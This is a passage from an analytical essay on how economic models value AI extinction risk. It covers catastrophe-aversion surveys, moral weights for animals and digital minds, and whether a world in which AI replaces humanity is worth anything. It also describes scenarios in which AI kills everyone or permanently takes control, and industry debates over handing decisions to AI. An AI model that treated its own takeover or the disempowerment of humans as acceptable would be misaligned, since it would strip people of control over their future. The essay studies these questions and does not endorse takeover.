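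Wording can reverse the results. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When the outcomes were worded as lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain option, but 78 percent chose the gamble when the same outcomes were worded as deaths.

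Most of these studies involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, in a world that otherwise carries on. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a thought experiment by Derek Parfit to ask about extinction. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted people who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

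| Version of the question | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| Victims become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Among 28 people devoted to reducing existential risk, 86 percent found extinction uniquely bad even in the standard version. Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the lost future. The large effect of describing a happy future suggests that many people are concerned about what extinction would prevent rather than how many people die at once.

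The standard question is also a demanding test of catastrophe aversion. The first 80 percent includes four times as many deaths as the last 20 percent, so a person will call extinction uniquely bad only if they consider each of the last deaths, on average, more than four times as bad as each of the first. In Bommier and Zuber's function, this requires a k above about 3.3, which implies a δ* below 4 percent for an AI that doubles wellbeing. Someone with k = 1 would give the same answer as the majority but accept only about half as much extinction risk as Jones's planner.

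Newer surveys also find that people think extinction is bad but rank preventing it below some other problems. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66 to 70 percent of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad. Most of the others thought it neither good nor bad. Of 185 Americans, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 ranked eight issues, they placed reducing the risk below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

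Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be to deserve top priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China, well above the median estimates of the actual risk, which were 5 and 15 percent. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but had no significant effect on how they ranked extinction against other issues. If the threshold measured a settled view of how bad extinction is, answering one extra question should not have halved it.

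### Adding an aversion term

A modeller who wants to include catastrophe aversion can multiply the loss from extinction by a factor M. In Jones's simple model with log utility, the planner then stops when M·v(c) reaches 10, instead of when v(c) reaches 10.

| M | Years of AI use | Accepted extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.2 | 23 | 21% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 6% |
| 1.67 or more | 0 | 0% |

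According to Rheinberger and Treich, the legal scholar Richard Posner did something similar in 2004 when he estimated the benefit of preventing extinction in 2100. He valued each of 12 billion lives at $28 million, a figure he set high to reflect the horror of extinction. That is 2.8 times Jones's $10 million, so M would be 2.8 and the planner would never switch the AI on.

Another approach is to raise the number of deaths to a power. Some European safety regulators use a related rule, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people may have to be more than ten times rarer. In the study of road accidents, people's choices implied a power of 0.84. With that power, 8 billion deaths together are as bad as about 210 million separate ones, while with a power of 1.2 they are as bad as about 765 billion. The road study involved between one and six deaths a year, so it is poor evidence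 about which power to use for 8 billion.

Better surveys could measure people's attitudes more reliably, but a planner would still have to decide which attitudes should count. Someone who thinks people overlook the long-term future might rely on the answers they give after being reminded of it, but someone who thinks the reminder biases those answers would not. If the model already includes future generations, M should cover only the additional badness of everyone dying together, to avoid counting the same loss twice. The experiments on extinction don't measure this additional badness separately, and leaving M at 1, as Jones does, assumes that it is zero.

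## What changes if animals and digital minds count?

Catastrophe aversion changes how much each human death matters, but it doesn't add animals or digital minds to the welfare sum. The welfare formula in Andrew Leigh's lecture, which the Australian Treasury published, is typical. It adds up the discounted utility of human consumption for as long as humanity survives and counts nothing afterwards, so an Earth full of wildlife but without people scores the same as a dead one. Jones, Growiec and Prettner also count only people's utility. Bostrom mentions "widespread suffering among humans and animals" as a cost of forgoing superintelligence, but his equations include only human years of life.

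To include other beings, a planner needs three numbers for each kind of being k: how many there are (N), their average wellbeing on the human scale (w), and a moral weight (a) that sets how much each unit of their wellbeing counts.

W = Σₖ aₖ · Nₖ · wₖ

The standard models set a at 1 for people and 0 for everything else.

### A small weight on many beings

In this example with invented numbers, an AI would double human wellbeing if it went well, so a planner who counts only people accepts any extinction risk up to 50 percent. Suppose the planner also counts animals, with 1,000 for every person and each given one thousandth of a person's moral weight. Before that weighting, an animal's year is either half as good as a person's or bad by the same amount, so the animals together add or subtract half of today's total human wellbeing.

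| Assumption about animals | Highest acceptable risk of human extinction |
|---|---|
| They don't count | 50% |
| Good lives, which continue whatever happens to people | 50% |
| Good lives, which end if AI kills everyone | 40% |
| Bad lives, which end if AI kills everyone | 67% |
| Bad lives, which continue if people die out but which a successful AI makes neutral | 60% |
| Bad lives, which continue if people die out but which people make neutral with or without AI | 40% |

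If the risk of catastrophe is 45 percent, a planner who ignores animals goes ahead with the AI, but one who thinks animals have good lives that the AI might end does not. If the risk is 55 percent, the planner who ignores animals refuses, but one who thinks animals have bad lives may go ahead. If animal suffering outweighed all human wellbeing, a planner who counted both would prefer an AI that was certain to kill every living thing to leaving the world as it is.

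Leigh estimates that there are between 1,000 and 100,000 sentient vertebrates for each person. At the top of that range, weighting each vertebrate at one hundred-thousandth of a person would be enough to produce the same table.

### How economists have included animals

Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, reviewed 73 publications on including animals for their own sake. They found that most official cost-benefit analyses either ignore animals or count them only through human preferences, such as what shoppers will pay for free-range eggs.

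An early exception is Blackorby and Donaldson (1992), in *Pigs and Guinea Pigs*, where the planner also cares about the wellbeing and number of farm animals. Even when farming is morally acceptable, they show, an unregulated market produces too many animals. Espinosa and Treich (2020), in *Animal welfare*, simplify this model. If each person eats n animals, and farmers spend q on each animal's living conditions, the planner maximises

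u(n) − q·n + a·n·v(q)

where u(n) is what people gain from eating meat and v(q) is the animal's own utility. With a at zero, the planner spends only what it takes to keep the animals alive. Raising a always improves their conditions, but it reduces their number only as long as their lives are bad. In the paper's worked example, the best n is 4.3 at a weight of 0.1 and 2.7 at 0.37, where the animals' utility reaches zero. It then climbs to 10.5 at a weight of 0.9, because each additional animal now makes the world better.

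The planner has to know whether a chicken's life is worth living, and the answer depends on whom we ask. Espinosa and Treich asked four groups of people about seven ways of raising chickens for meat. For the best of the four intensive systems, 63 percent of farm-animal experts thought the chicken's life was worth living, compared with 25 percent of students and almost none of the animal-ethics experts and activists. The farm-animal experts know the most about chickens, but many work for the industry.

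In *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, Espinosa and Treich (2025) use a more recent formula from Mark Budolfson and co-authors that separates measuring an animal's wellbeing from choosing its moral weight, two judgments that are easy to confuse. The formula splits wellbeing into a score for how well the animal's life is going by the standards of its species and a "utility potential" that converts the score to the human scale. The utility potential is an empirical matter, at least in principle, while the moral weight is a choice about how much equal amounts of wellbeing should count. Espinosa and Treich suggest a parallel with the choice of discount factors between generations. The parallel is close because a planner can discount wellbeing merely because it belongs to an animal, much as a planner can discount it merely because it belongs to someone born later.

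Estimates of the empirical part differ widely. One method compares neuron counts. A chicken has about 61 million neurons in its forebrain and a human about 21 billion in the cortex, which gives the chicken a utility potential of 0.003, where a human's is 1. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* instead compare how intense an animal's pleasures and pains could be with how intense ours are. According to Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained*, the researchers reviewed 90 traits across 11 species and estimated about 0.33 for chickens and 0.52 for pigs.

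Suppose that a larger cage raises a hen's welfare for a year by a quarter of its full range. At Jones's $250,000 for a year of human life, and with a moral weight of 1, that improvement is worth about $180 if we count neurons and about $20,600 if we use the traits. Neither method measures what a hen feels. Brain functions don't grow in proportion to the number of neurons, and the Rethink Priorities figures are based on the assumptions that the animals are sentient and that only pleasure and pain matter.

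Espinosa and Treich surveyed 1,526 French people about how much animal suffering should count. About 93 percent wanted public decisions to consider it directly, and most wanted it to count at least as much as the same amount of human suffering. Yet most French chickens come from intensive farms, which illustrates the gap Marglin described between people's views as citizens and their choices as buyers. A planner would set the moral weight, a, at about 1 based on the survey but much lower based on supermarket sales.

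### Would animals be better off without us?

Nearly all sentient animals are wild. Leigh's lecture cites the philosopher Gary O'Brien for the possibility that most of them experience more suffering than enjoyment, and that the total welfare of animals on Earth is already negative. If so, human survival might matter to animals mainly because people could one day reduce their suffering.

In *The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism*, O'Brien (2024) discusses how human extinction would affect wild animals. Most wild animals belong to species that have huge numbers of offspring, nearly all of which soon starve or are eaten. Natural selection will keep producing such lives for as long as Earth is habitable, perhaps another billion years, unless someone intervenes. Only humans might ever be able to do so, for example by editing the genes of wild populations. If we died out, that chance would disappear,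 and wildlife would probably spread onto the land we now use.

Leigh says O'Brien argues that most wild animals may have bad lives, but O'Brien explicitly states this as an assumption. His deliberately low estimate is that ten trillion animals die each year after one minute of net suffering each, which adds up to about 19 million years of suffering (O'Brien gives 18.2 million). Humans collectively live 8 billion years each year, so on this estimate the world's total welfare is negative only if a year of such suffering is more than 400 times as bad as an average human year is good. With his higher figure of a quadrillion deaths, it would need to be about four times as bad, and being eaten alive could easily be that bad.

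Other researchers doubt that suffering predominates. In *Positive wild animal welfare*, Browning and Veit (2023) try to debunk the "hellish" picture of nature, which they think has replaced an equally unsupported idyllic one. They argue that until scientists can measure wild animals' welfare, the debate rests on intuitions that could support either conclusion. In 1995, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published an evolutionary model that implied more suffering than enjoyment. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019), Ng and Zach Groff report an error in that model. The corrected model doesn't show which predominates, and in it a higher rate of failure to reproduce can raise or lower average welfare.

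Even if wild animals' lives are bad, human survival could increase the total suffering. O'Brien warns that people might take animals to other planets, or contaminate those planets with microbes that eventually evolve into animals. He therefore recommends strict controls on spacecraft as well as efforts to prevent human extinction. *Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?* argues that nearly all the value of preventing extinction lies in its effects on animals, whether that means preserving their lives or keeping people around to relieve their suffering. Someone could accept that argument and still not know whether extinction would be good or bad overall.

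A different objection is that animals' welfare would outweigh everyone else's. In *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, O'Brien points out that on the total view, enough animals with lives barely worth living are better than a smaller number of happier humans. Most people would see that as a reason to reject adding up welfare this way, or at least to give animals a low moral weight, but a weight chosen to put humans first is no longer an estimate of anything about animals.

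### Digital minds

Future minds might also run on computers. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that such minds could turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than we can. People could copy them in minutes, whereas raising a human takes two decades. They would need electricity instead of food and housing, and could think much faster than a brain, so they could experience many years' worth of life in a single year. Their designers might also give them more intense pleasures than ours, or pleasures that don't fade with repetition.

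Suppose, using invented numbers, that a digital mind runs at 100 times human speed and costs $4,000 a year. The $40,000 that one American consumes in a year would support ten of these minds, which would together experience 1,000 years in that time. A planner who thought there was a 1 percent chance that they felt anything, but who would count them fully if they did, would credit them with ten expected years of experience against the American's one. O'Brien notes that even digital people might not be the best use of the computers. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so a planner who maximised total pleasure might run digital mice instead.

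Shulman and Bostrom consider giving digital minds 99.99 percent of all resources and people 0.01 percent, and don't conclude that people should hand over everything. For someone who wants the largest total utility, this split is almost as good as giving digital minds everything. If AI makes the economy vast enough, people could still be very rich on their share. The compromise works because human utility flattens as consumption grows, so it also depends on γ.

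Nobody knows whether any AI system is or will be conscious. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility of conscious or strongly agentic AI in the near future, and that this possibility is enough to oblige companies to start assessing their systems. In introducing an interview with the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, recorded in December 2025, Qureshi and Wiblin warn that a mistake about which AI systems matter could be "among the largest moral errors in history" if those systems multiply on a huge scale.

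The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes the opposing side in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), arguing that consciousness probably depends on being alive, with a body that must constantly regulate itself to keep going, and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it. He thinks people see minds in chatbots largely because they associate language with consciousness. He doesn't rule out conscious machines, but considers them unlikely unless AI becomes much more like a brain or a living thing. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are weak evidence either way, because it has learned from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings.

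If Seth is right, a weight of zero is correct for today's systems. No experiment could currently establish whether the illustration should use 1 percent or one in a billion, and enough copies of a system could outweigh humanity at either weight. It is also uncertain whether those copies would add or subtract value, because a system that can feel might suffer.

### Workers who count as equipment

Growth models leave no room for this uncertainty, because they treat AI as capital, like a lorry or a power station. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), which Jones wrote with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, starts from a simple version. If machines do a share s of the economy's tasks and people do the rest, output is

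Y = A · K^s · L^(1−s)

where A is productivity, K is capital and L is human labour. As AI takes over more tasks, s rises. A planner who adds up utility then counts only what people consume from Y. A million AI systems in a data centre enter K, and they affect welfare only by making people richer. Whether they loved or hated their work would make no difference. If better conditions for them cost 1 percent of output, the planner would refuse, just as the planner with a = 0 spends only the minimum on chickens.

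To count AI systems, the planner would have to add a term a·N·w for them and also decide how much output to spend on their wellbeing instead of human consumption. Human extinction would no longer automatically score zero, because AI systems might outlive us, as the next section discusses.

### Is zero a simplification?

Bostrom gives a sensible reason for leaving digital minds out of his model. He considers them important, but thinks that including them from the start would obscure simpler points. The philosopher Christian Tarsney similarly defends leaving out animals. Browning and Veit (2026) report his view that the sign and size of the effects on animals are very unclear, and that including them would probably change the numerical results only to a limited extent. They object that almost all moral theories give animals' interests some importance.

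Tarsney's first point weakens the second, because if the sign is unclear, even a moderate effect can reverse a recommendation. Faunalytics adds that people who avoid comparing species still make the comparison, but without examining it. A modeller could reasonably reply that good and bad effects on other beings are equally likely, so zero is the best guess. But that is a claim about their expected wellbeing, which evidence could change, whereas with a moral weight of zero, no evidence about animals or digital minds would affect the result.

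If future people's lives would be good, leaving them out gives a lower bound on how much safety spending is justified. Leigh treats animals the same way, saying that standard methods support large spending on preventing extinction even if animals and the unborn count for nothing. But if animals' lives are bad and would end along with ours, counting them weakens the case for preventing extinction, so the figure for humans alone is not a lower bound.

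A modeller can test how much the omission matters without choosing a moral weight. In the first illustration, if the AI has a 45 percent extinction risk and animals have good lives that would end with ours, the planner's answer changes from yes to no once the animals' weighted wellbeing exceeds 22 percent of the human total. With 1,000 animals per person, each half as well off as a person, a moral weight above about 1 in 2,250 would cross that threshold.

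## Is a world where AI replaces humanity worth nothing?

If an AI killed everyone and went on running factories, the economic models would value what followed at zero. To see how much depends on that zero, let U₀ be welfare without AI, U_ai welfare if the AI goes well, and V the value of the world after the AI has killed us. A planner facing an extinction risk δ is indifferent when

(1 − δ)·U_ai + δ·V = U₀, which gives δ* = (U_ai − U₀)/(U_ai − V)

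When V is zero, this is Jones's break-even rule. In his case with 10 percent growth and γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent, so U₀ is 95.1 percent of U_ai. If V is half of U_ai, the denominator halves and the threshold doubles to 9.8 percent. If the world after us is bad enough that V equals −U_ai, the denominator doubles and the threshold falls to about 2.5 percent. The same multiples apply to the other models.

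| Model | V = −U_ai | V = 0 | V = half of U_ai | V = 90% of U_ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ = 2 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 49% |
| Jones, γ = 2, AI also halves the death rate | 14.5% | 29% | 58% | any risk |
| Jones, γ = 1.01 | 17.5% | 35% | 70% | any risk |
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5, ρ = 3%, 30% growth | 0.14% | 0.28% | 0.56% | 2.8% |

Once V reaches U₀, the planner accepts any risk, because even the worst outcome is at least as good as doing without AI. If V is higher than U_ai, the planner prefers an AI that kills everyone to one that goes well.

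A planner who is unsure about V has to use its expected value, and a small chance of an enormous value can dominate that expectation. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the AI systems feel nothing and a 1 percent chance that their world is worth 100 times U_ai. The expected V then equals U_ai, so the planner would launch an AI even if it were certain to kill everyone. Adding a 1 percent chance of equally vast suffering brings the expected V back to zero.

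Jones's selfish baseline and Bostrom's 2026 paper count only people alive today. This excludes future AI systems, which gives a reason to value a world where AI replaces humanity at zero, whatever those systems are like. But Jones's one-time gamble counts future people in full, so setting V at zero there requires assuming either that the AI successors would have no wellbeing or that their wellbeing doesn't matter.

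### Production without people

Growiec and Prettner describe five ways in which an AI that has taken over the economy could fail us.

| What goes wrong | What happens to people | Does production continue? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI pursues a good that people don't value, such as paperclips | they die at once | yes |
| Its idea of consumption leaves out something people need, such as oxygen | they die once the AI can produce everything else without it | yes |
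| Its idea of consumption includes something lethal, such as a new addictive drug | they die at once or later | yes |
| Growth has dangerous side effects that the AI ignores | they die out eventually | depends on the catastrophe |
| The AI stops working | they may survive, perhaps with primitive technology | only what people can manage themselves |

In the first case, the AI chooses how much of its favoured good, C†, to make at each date so as to maximise

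∫ e^(−ρt) · u(C†(t)) dt

The AI invests whatever output it doesn't turn into C† in more machines. In a fully automated economy, output is roughly proportional to the stock of machines, so production doesn't fall when the people die. At 30 percent growth, the economy would be 20 times as large after a decade. Growiec and Prettner still assign this future zero welfare from the first day.

A benevolent AI in their model solves the same problem, except that human consumption, C, replaces C†. The mathematics is identical, and the two cases differ only in which good the modeller judges to have value. Growiec and Prettner openly call their perspective "human-centric", and hardly anyone would object if C† is paperclips. The judgment is harder if C† is something that matters to beings with feelings, or if the machines doing the work can suffer. An AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to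 prevent it, so V could well be negative.

In the fourth case, where γ = 1.5, ρ is 3 percent and growth is 30 percent, the planner tolerates a yearly extinction risk that levels off at no more than about 1 in 11,000. If the world after us were always half as good as the human one it replaced, the planner would tolerate about twice that risk, which is still very small.

### Are AI systems our heirs?

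Some people think V could be high. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name, and the economist Robin Hanson has argued that much of the fear of AI is fear of how strange any descendants would be. The most prominent advocate today is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by reward. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, to be embraced with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

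In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave a four-step argument that AI or technologically augmented humans will succeed us: no government or consensus controls what humanity does; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions; they won't stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Patel accepted all four steps. But they concern what will happen, so at most they help a planner estimate δ. Someone could fully accept the argument and still think V is zero.

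Sutton judged the value of the outcome by kinship. He said we can regard AI systems as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or regard them as alien and be horrified, and that "it's our choice". Patel replied that kinship is a poor guide to that value, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of them. He thought we should try to give AI systems good values, as parents do with children, without planning their lives. Sutton doubted that there are universal values everyone could agree on.

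Patel's reply is good, but it creates a difficulty for the models. The models count the consumption of people living in 2500 in full, however cruel or strange those people's values may be. If an AI successor must share our values for its wellbeing to count, it is unclear why the same condition shouldn't apply to human descendants.

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. If he is right, the models also overstate U_ai, because they treat AI systems as equipment.

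Others think V depends on what kind of AI replaces us. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked when it would be morally valuable to be succeeded by an unaligned AI, meaning one that isn't trying to do what people want. He distinguished between whether an AI has experiences that matter morally and whether it wants good things. He thought what it wants mattered more for the long-run future, because an AI that felt nothing could still fill the world with happy beings, and one with rich feelings could fill it with paperclips. One of his examples of a possible good successor was a civilisation that had evolved inside a computer simulation. Someone who would rather hand the world to such a civilisation than run a 10 percent risk that nothing survives is putting V at 90 percent of U_ai or more, which is the last column of the first table.

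*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 forum post by Matthew Barnett, argues that people assume a low V because they picture a paperclip maximiser. Part of Barnett's evidence is a Twitter poll, which is weak. For a utilitarian who counts all wellbeing equally, Barnett finds arguments on both sides about whether unaligned AI systems would create less conscious experience than aligned ones, so the value of aligning AI is very uncertain. That value is much clearer for someone who cares about the human species or about people alive today. Two readers who agree about everything the AI would do and feel could therefore still put V at opposite ends of the table.

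### What a successor might not replace

*Why I am not a successionist* imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The essay contrasts this with the evolution of chimpanzee-like ancestors into us, and prefers a future with our actual descendants even if they spread more slowly and enjoy less total wellbeing. But it agrees that building a worthy successor would be worth trying if human extinction were almost inevitable. Together, these views put V above zero but below U₀ in the formula.

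This attachment to our own descendants is not necessarily a mistake. Most parents would refuse to trade their child for a happier one. But a planner is supposed to be impartial, and a critic could ask why loyalty should go to unborn genetic descendants rather than to the people and AI systems that will share the world with us.

The fragility of human values is another reason to set V low, even for someone with no attachment to the species. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that losing a single component of our values could ruin the future. A mind that shared all of them except our dislike of boredom might fill the universe with one excellent experience, repeated for ever. Growiec and Prettner's second failure case has the same structure, but the missing component is oxygen rather than novelty. People die without oxygen, whereas a planner who adds up pleasure would score the repeated experience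 very highly. Whether that future is good depends on what makes a life good, and a more precise V wouldn't settle that.

It can also be unclear whether humanity has been replaced. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) objects that the term covers only people who would hand the world to separate AI systems. Many others in Silicon Valley reject that but want to merge with machines or upload their minds to computers, and so become the posthumans who take over. Torres regards both as ways of ending our species. A modeller who counts uploaded people as people would record the uploading outcome as survival and give it U_ai or more, whereas one who counts only biological humans would record it as extinction.

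Public statements seldom make clear which future the speaker has in mind. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) recounts an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated at length over whether the human race should survive, said yes, then explained that he wanted people to transform themselves radically. In October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Many readers understood Musk the same way, but he didn't say in the post what would happen to people.

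### Survival without control

An AI might also take over and leave everyone alive. Jones mentions that humans could be "left behind or even annihilated", but his model includes only annihilation. Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment in their probability of doom. Yet in their best case, which they call cornucopia, an AI also makes all the important decisions, and they expect any takeover to be irreversible. The AI in cornucopia has the same goals as people, and because their formula contains only consumption and survival, losing control does not itself lower welfare.

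A small loss would be enough to change the recommendation. In Jones's case with γ = 2, a successful AI is better than no AI by only 4.9 percent of U_ai. If success also meant giving up self-government, a planner who valued self-government at more than that would refuse even a perfectly safe AI. In Growiec and Prettner's case with γ = 1.5, a loss of 0.28 percent would be enough.

People in the AI industry now argue about this openly. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a developer at a large AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule us permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. In early December, Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had denied that he or his company supports such a handover. Williams argues that Amodei's writing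 and more explicit remarks by other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community favours a handover, and says the public strongly opposes one.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, provided that they reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. He thinks this would be much better than locking in today's values or keeping humans in control. Growiec and Prettner also want an AI that can revise its goals, but only so that those goals represent human welfare more accurately. If an AI concluded after long reflection that human consumption mattered less than something else, they would call the AI misaligned, while Bentham's Bulldog might call the change moral progress.

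On the podcast The Trajectory, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead describes a worthy successor as a wiser civilisation, in which AI tools help people think more clearly about what is good. On that account, the successor is a version of U_ai and does not involve V.

### A good world, wrongly made

Suppose everyone alive freely decides to have no children and to leave the planet to AI systems. Now suppose instead that the AI systems kill everyone tonight. A century later, the planet could be identical in both cases. The formula can include the years of life the victims lost, but a high enough V outweighs that loss, and the formula has no term for the wrong of killing.

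V therefore measures only how good the resulting world is, not whether anyone may bring it about by killing people or risking their deaths. Believing in worthy successors doesn't commit a person to any view on whether that is permissible. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, which rules out the outcome δ describes.

One way to separate the two is to write V as S − K, where S is the value of the successors' world and K is the badness of the killing, over and above the wellbeing the victims lose. The threshold becomes

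δ* = (U_ai − U₀)/(U_ai − S + K)

Suppose the successors' world is exactly as good as a human world without AI, so S equals U₀. In Jones's 4.9 percent case, a planner who sets K at zero accepts any risk. The threshold is 8.9 percent if K is half of U_ai and 4.7 percent if K equals U_ai, which is close to what Jones gets by ignoring successors. A planner who thinks AI successors are worthless can therefore make almost the same recommendation as one who thinks they are as valuable as we are but that killing us would be a terrible wrong.

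Many people who believe in rights would reject K as well. Successors who are numerous and happy enough can outweigh any finite K, whereas a right not to be killed is supposed to hold even when violating it would do more good. These people would put a limit on δ and let the planner maximise welfare only within it. The limit can't be zero, since driving a car also puts other people at some risk of death without their consent. It might be one in a million, or higher if most people had agreed to the gamble. Someone has to choose that number too, but it wouldn't depend on V. A planner who was certain that AI successors would be happier and wiser than we are would still have to refuse a 1 percent risk of killing everyone.

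## Can moral disagreement be averaged into one number?

People who agree about everything an AI might do can still disagree about ρ, γ and whose lives count. An economist who needs a single value for a model might average their views, as if they were repeated measurements of one thing. Economists have a well-known way of averaging views on discount rates, and the result depends heavily on what they average.

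### Gamma discounting

Suppose half of a panel would discount at 1 percent a year and half at 5 percent. At 1 percent, $1 million arriving in 100 years is worth $368,000 today, and at 5 percent it is worth $6,700. The average is $187,000, equivalent to discounting at a single rate of 1.7 percent. Over 10 years, the same method gives an effective rate of 2.8 percent. The effective rate falls over longer periods because discounting at 5 percent reduces distant sums to almost nothing, so after a century the value calculated at 1 percent accounts for 98 percent of the average. Averaging the two rates instead would give 3 percent for every period and value the $1 million at $50,000.

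Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applied this method to the opinions of 2,160 economists. He had emailed them to ask "what real interest rate" they thought governments should use for projects to limit climate change, and their answers ranged from −3 to 27 percent. If expert i answers rᵢ, the effective rate R for a benefit H years away satisfies

e^(−R·H) = (1/n)·Σᵢ e^(−rᵢH)

The answers closely followed a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values. The method takes its name from that curve and has nothing to do with the curvature γ. If α and λ are the curve's two parameters, the sum simplifies to

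R(H) = (α/H)·ln(1 + H/λ)

*Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) re-estimated the curve from the positive answers and found α = 2.54 and λ = 63.08, which implies an average rate of about 4 percent. The table compares the resulting schedule with a constant 4 percent rate.

| Years until the benefit | Effective rate | $1 million is worth today | At a constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
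| 1 | 4.00% | $961,000 | $961,000 |
| 30 | 3.29% | $372,000 | $301,000 |
| 100 | 2.41% | $90,000 | $18,000 |
| 400 | 1.27% | $6,300 | 11 cents |

Leaving out the answers at or below zero matters a great deal. At least one economist answered −3 percent. If we averaged all 2,160 answers directly, that answer alone would make a dollar in 256 years worth more than a dollar today, whatever the others answered. Pure time preference (ρ) has a similar problem at zero, the most common answer when economists were later asked about it. With no other discounting, one answer of zero makes the average value of an endless stream of wellbeing infinite.

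*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* calls the very long run under this method a "dictatorship of the patient". It describes the method as intuitive, since people with high discount rates hardly care about the distant future and so have little at stake there. But they do care about what they pay today. Someone who discounts at 5 percent objects to paying $187,000 now for a benefit they value at $6,700, and the method gives that objection little weight.

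### Forecasts and moral opinions

Freeman and Groom, who later reviewed the British discount rate, point out that an economist could have answered Weitzman's question with either a forecast of future interest rates or a view about fairness between generations. They argue that these two kinds of answer should be treated differently.

If the answers are forecasts of one true rate, each contains some error, and the errors tend to cancel. For n independent and unbiased forecasts with average r̄ and variance σ², the effective rate is approximately

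R(H) = r̄ − σ²H/(2n)

With 2,160 forecasts the last term is tiny, so the rate stays close to 4 percent for centuries. Economists read the same papers and make similar mistakes, so Freeman and Groom also consider the case where the survey contains only as much information as 12 independent forecasts. Even then, the 400-year rate is 72 percent of the short-term rate, compared with 32 percent under gamma discounting. The estimated damage from a ton of carbon is about $5 if the survey answers are read as forecasts and about $16 under gamma discounting.

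If the answers are moral opinions, there may be no errors to cancel. Asking another thousand economists would measure their disagreement more precisely but wouldn't reduce it. The planner then needs a fair compromise. One of several options is a majority vote on a single rate, which would pick the median. On the fitted curve the median is about 3.5 percent, which makes $1 million in a century worth $30,000 today. Gamma discounting gives three times as much from the same opinions.

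Freeman and Groom think gamma discounting is defensible as a compromise between moral opinions, though "contentious". One defence is to imagine the experts trading with each other. Impatient experts buy more consumption now and patient ones buy more later, so the patient ones increasingly determine the long-run rate. But the trade produces Weitzman's equal weights only if each expert's initial wealth is inversely proportional to their ρ, so giving every opinion the same weight doesn't treat the experts equally. In the case with rates of 1 and 5 percent and no economic growth, the patient expert has to start with five times as much wealth as the impatient one. If they start with equal wealth, the effective rate over 100 years is 2.7 percent instead of 1.7.

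In *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, Gollier (2016) argues more fundamentally that no social preference within the standard framework of discounted expected utility generally supports the rule. By then, Britain, France and Norway were using the rule to evaluate long-term policies.

Polls about AI can leave the same ambiguity. The University of Chicago's Clark Center regularly asks panels of economists whether they agree with short statements. Clark Center Forum's September column *AI Risks* (2026) opens with Anthropic employees' fears of human extinction but soon turns to share prices and debt. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, the center asked its finance panel whether the money invested in AI endangers the wider economy and whether the way it circulates within the industry adds to the danger. Neither question concerns extinction or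 how much risk would be worth taking.

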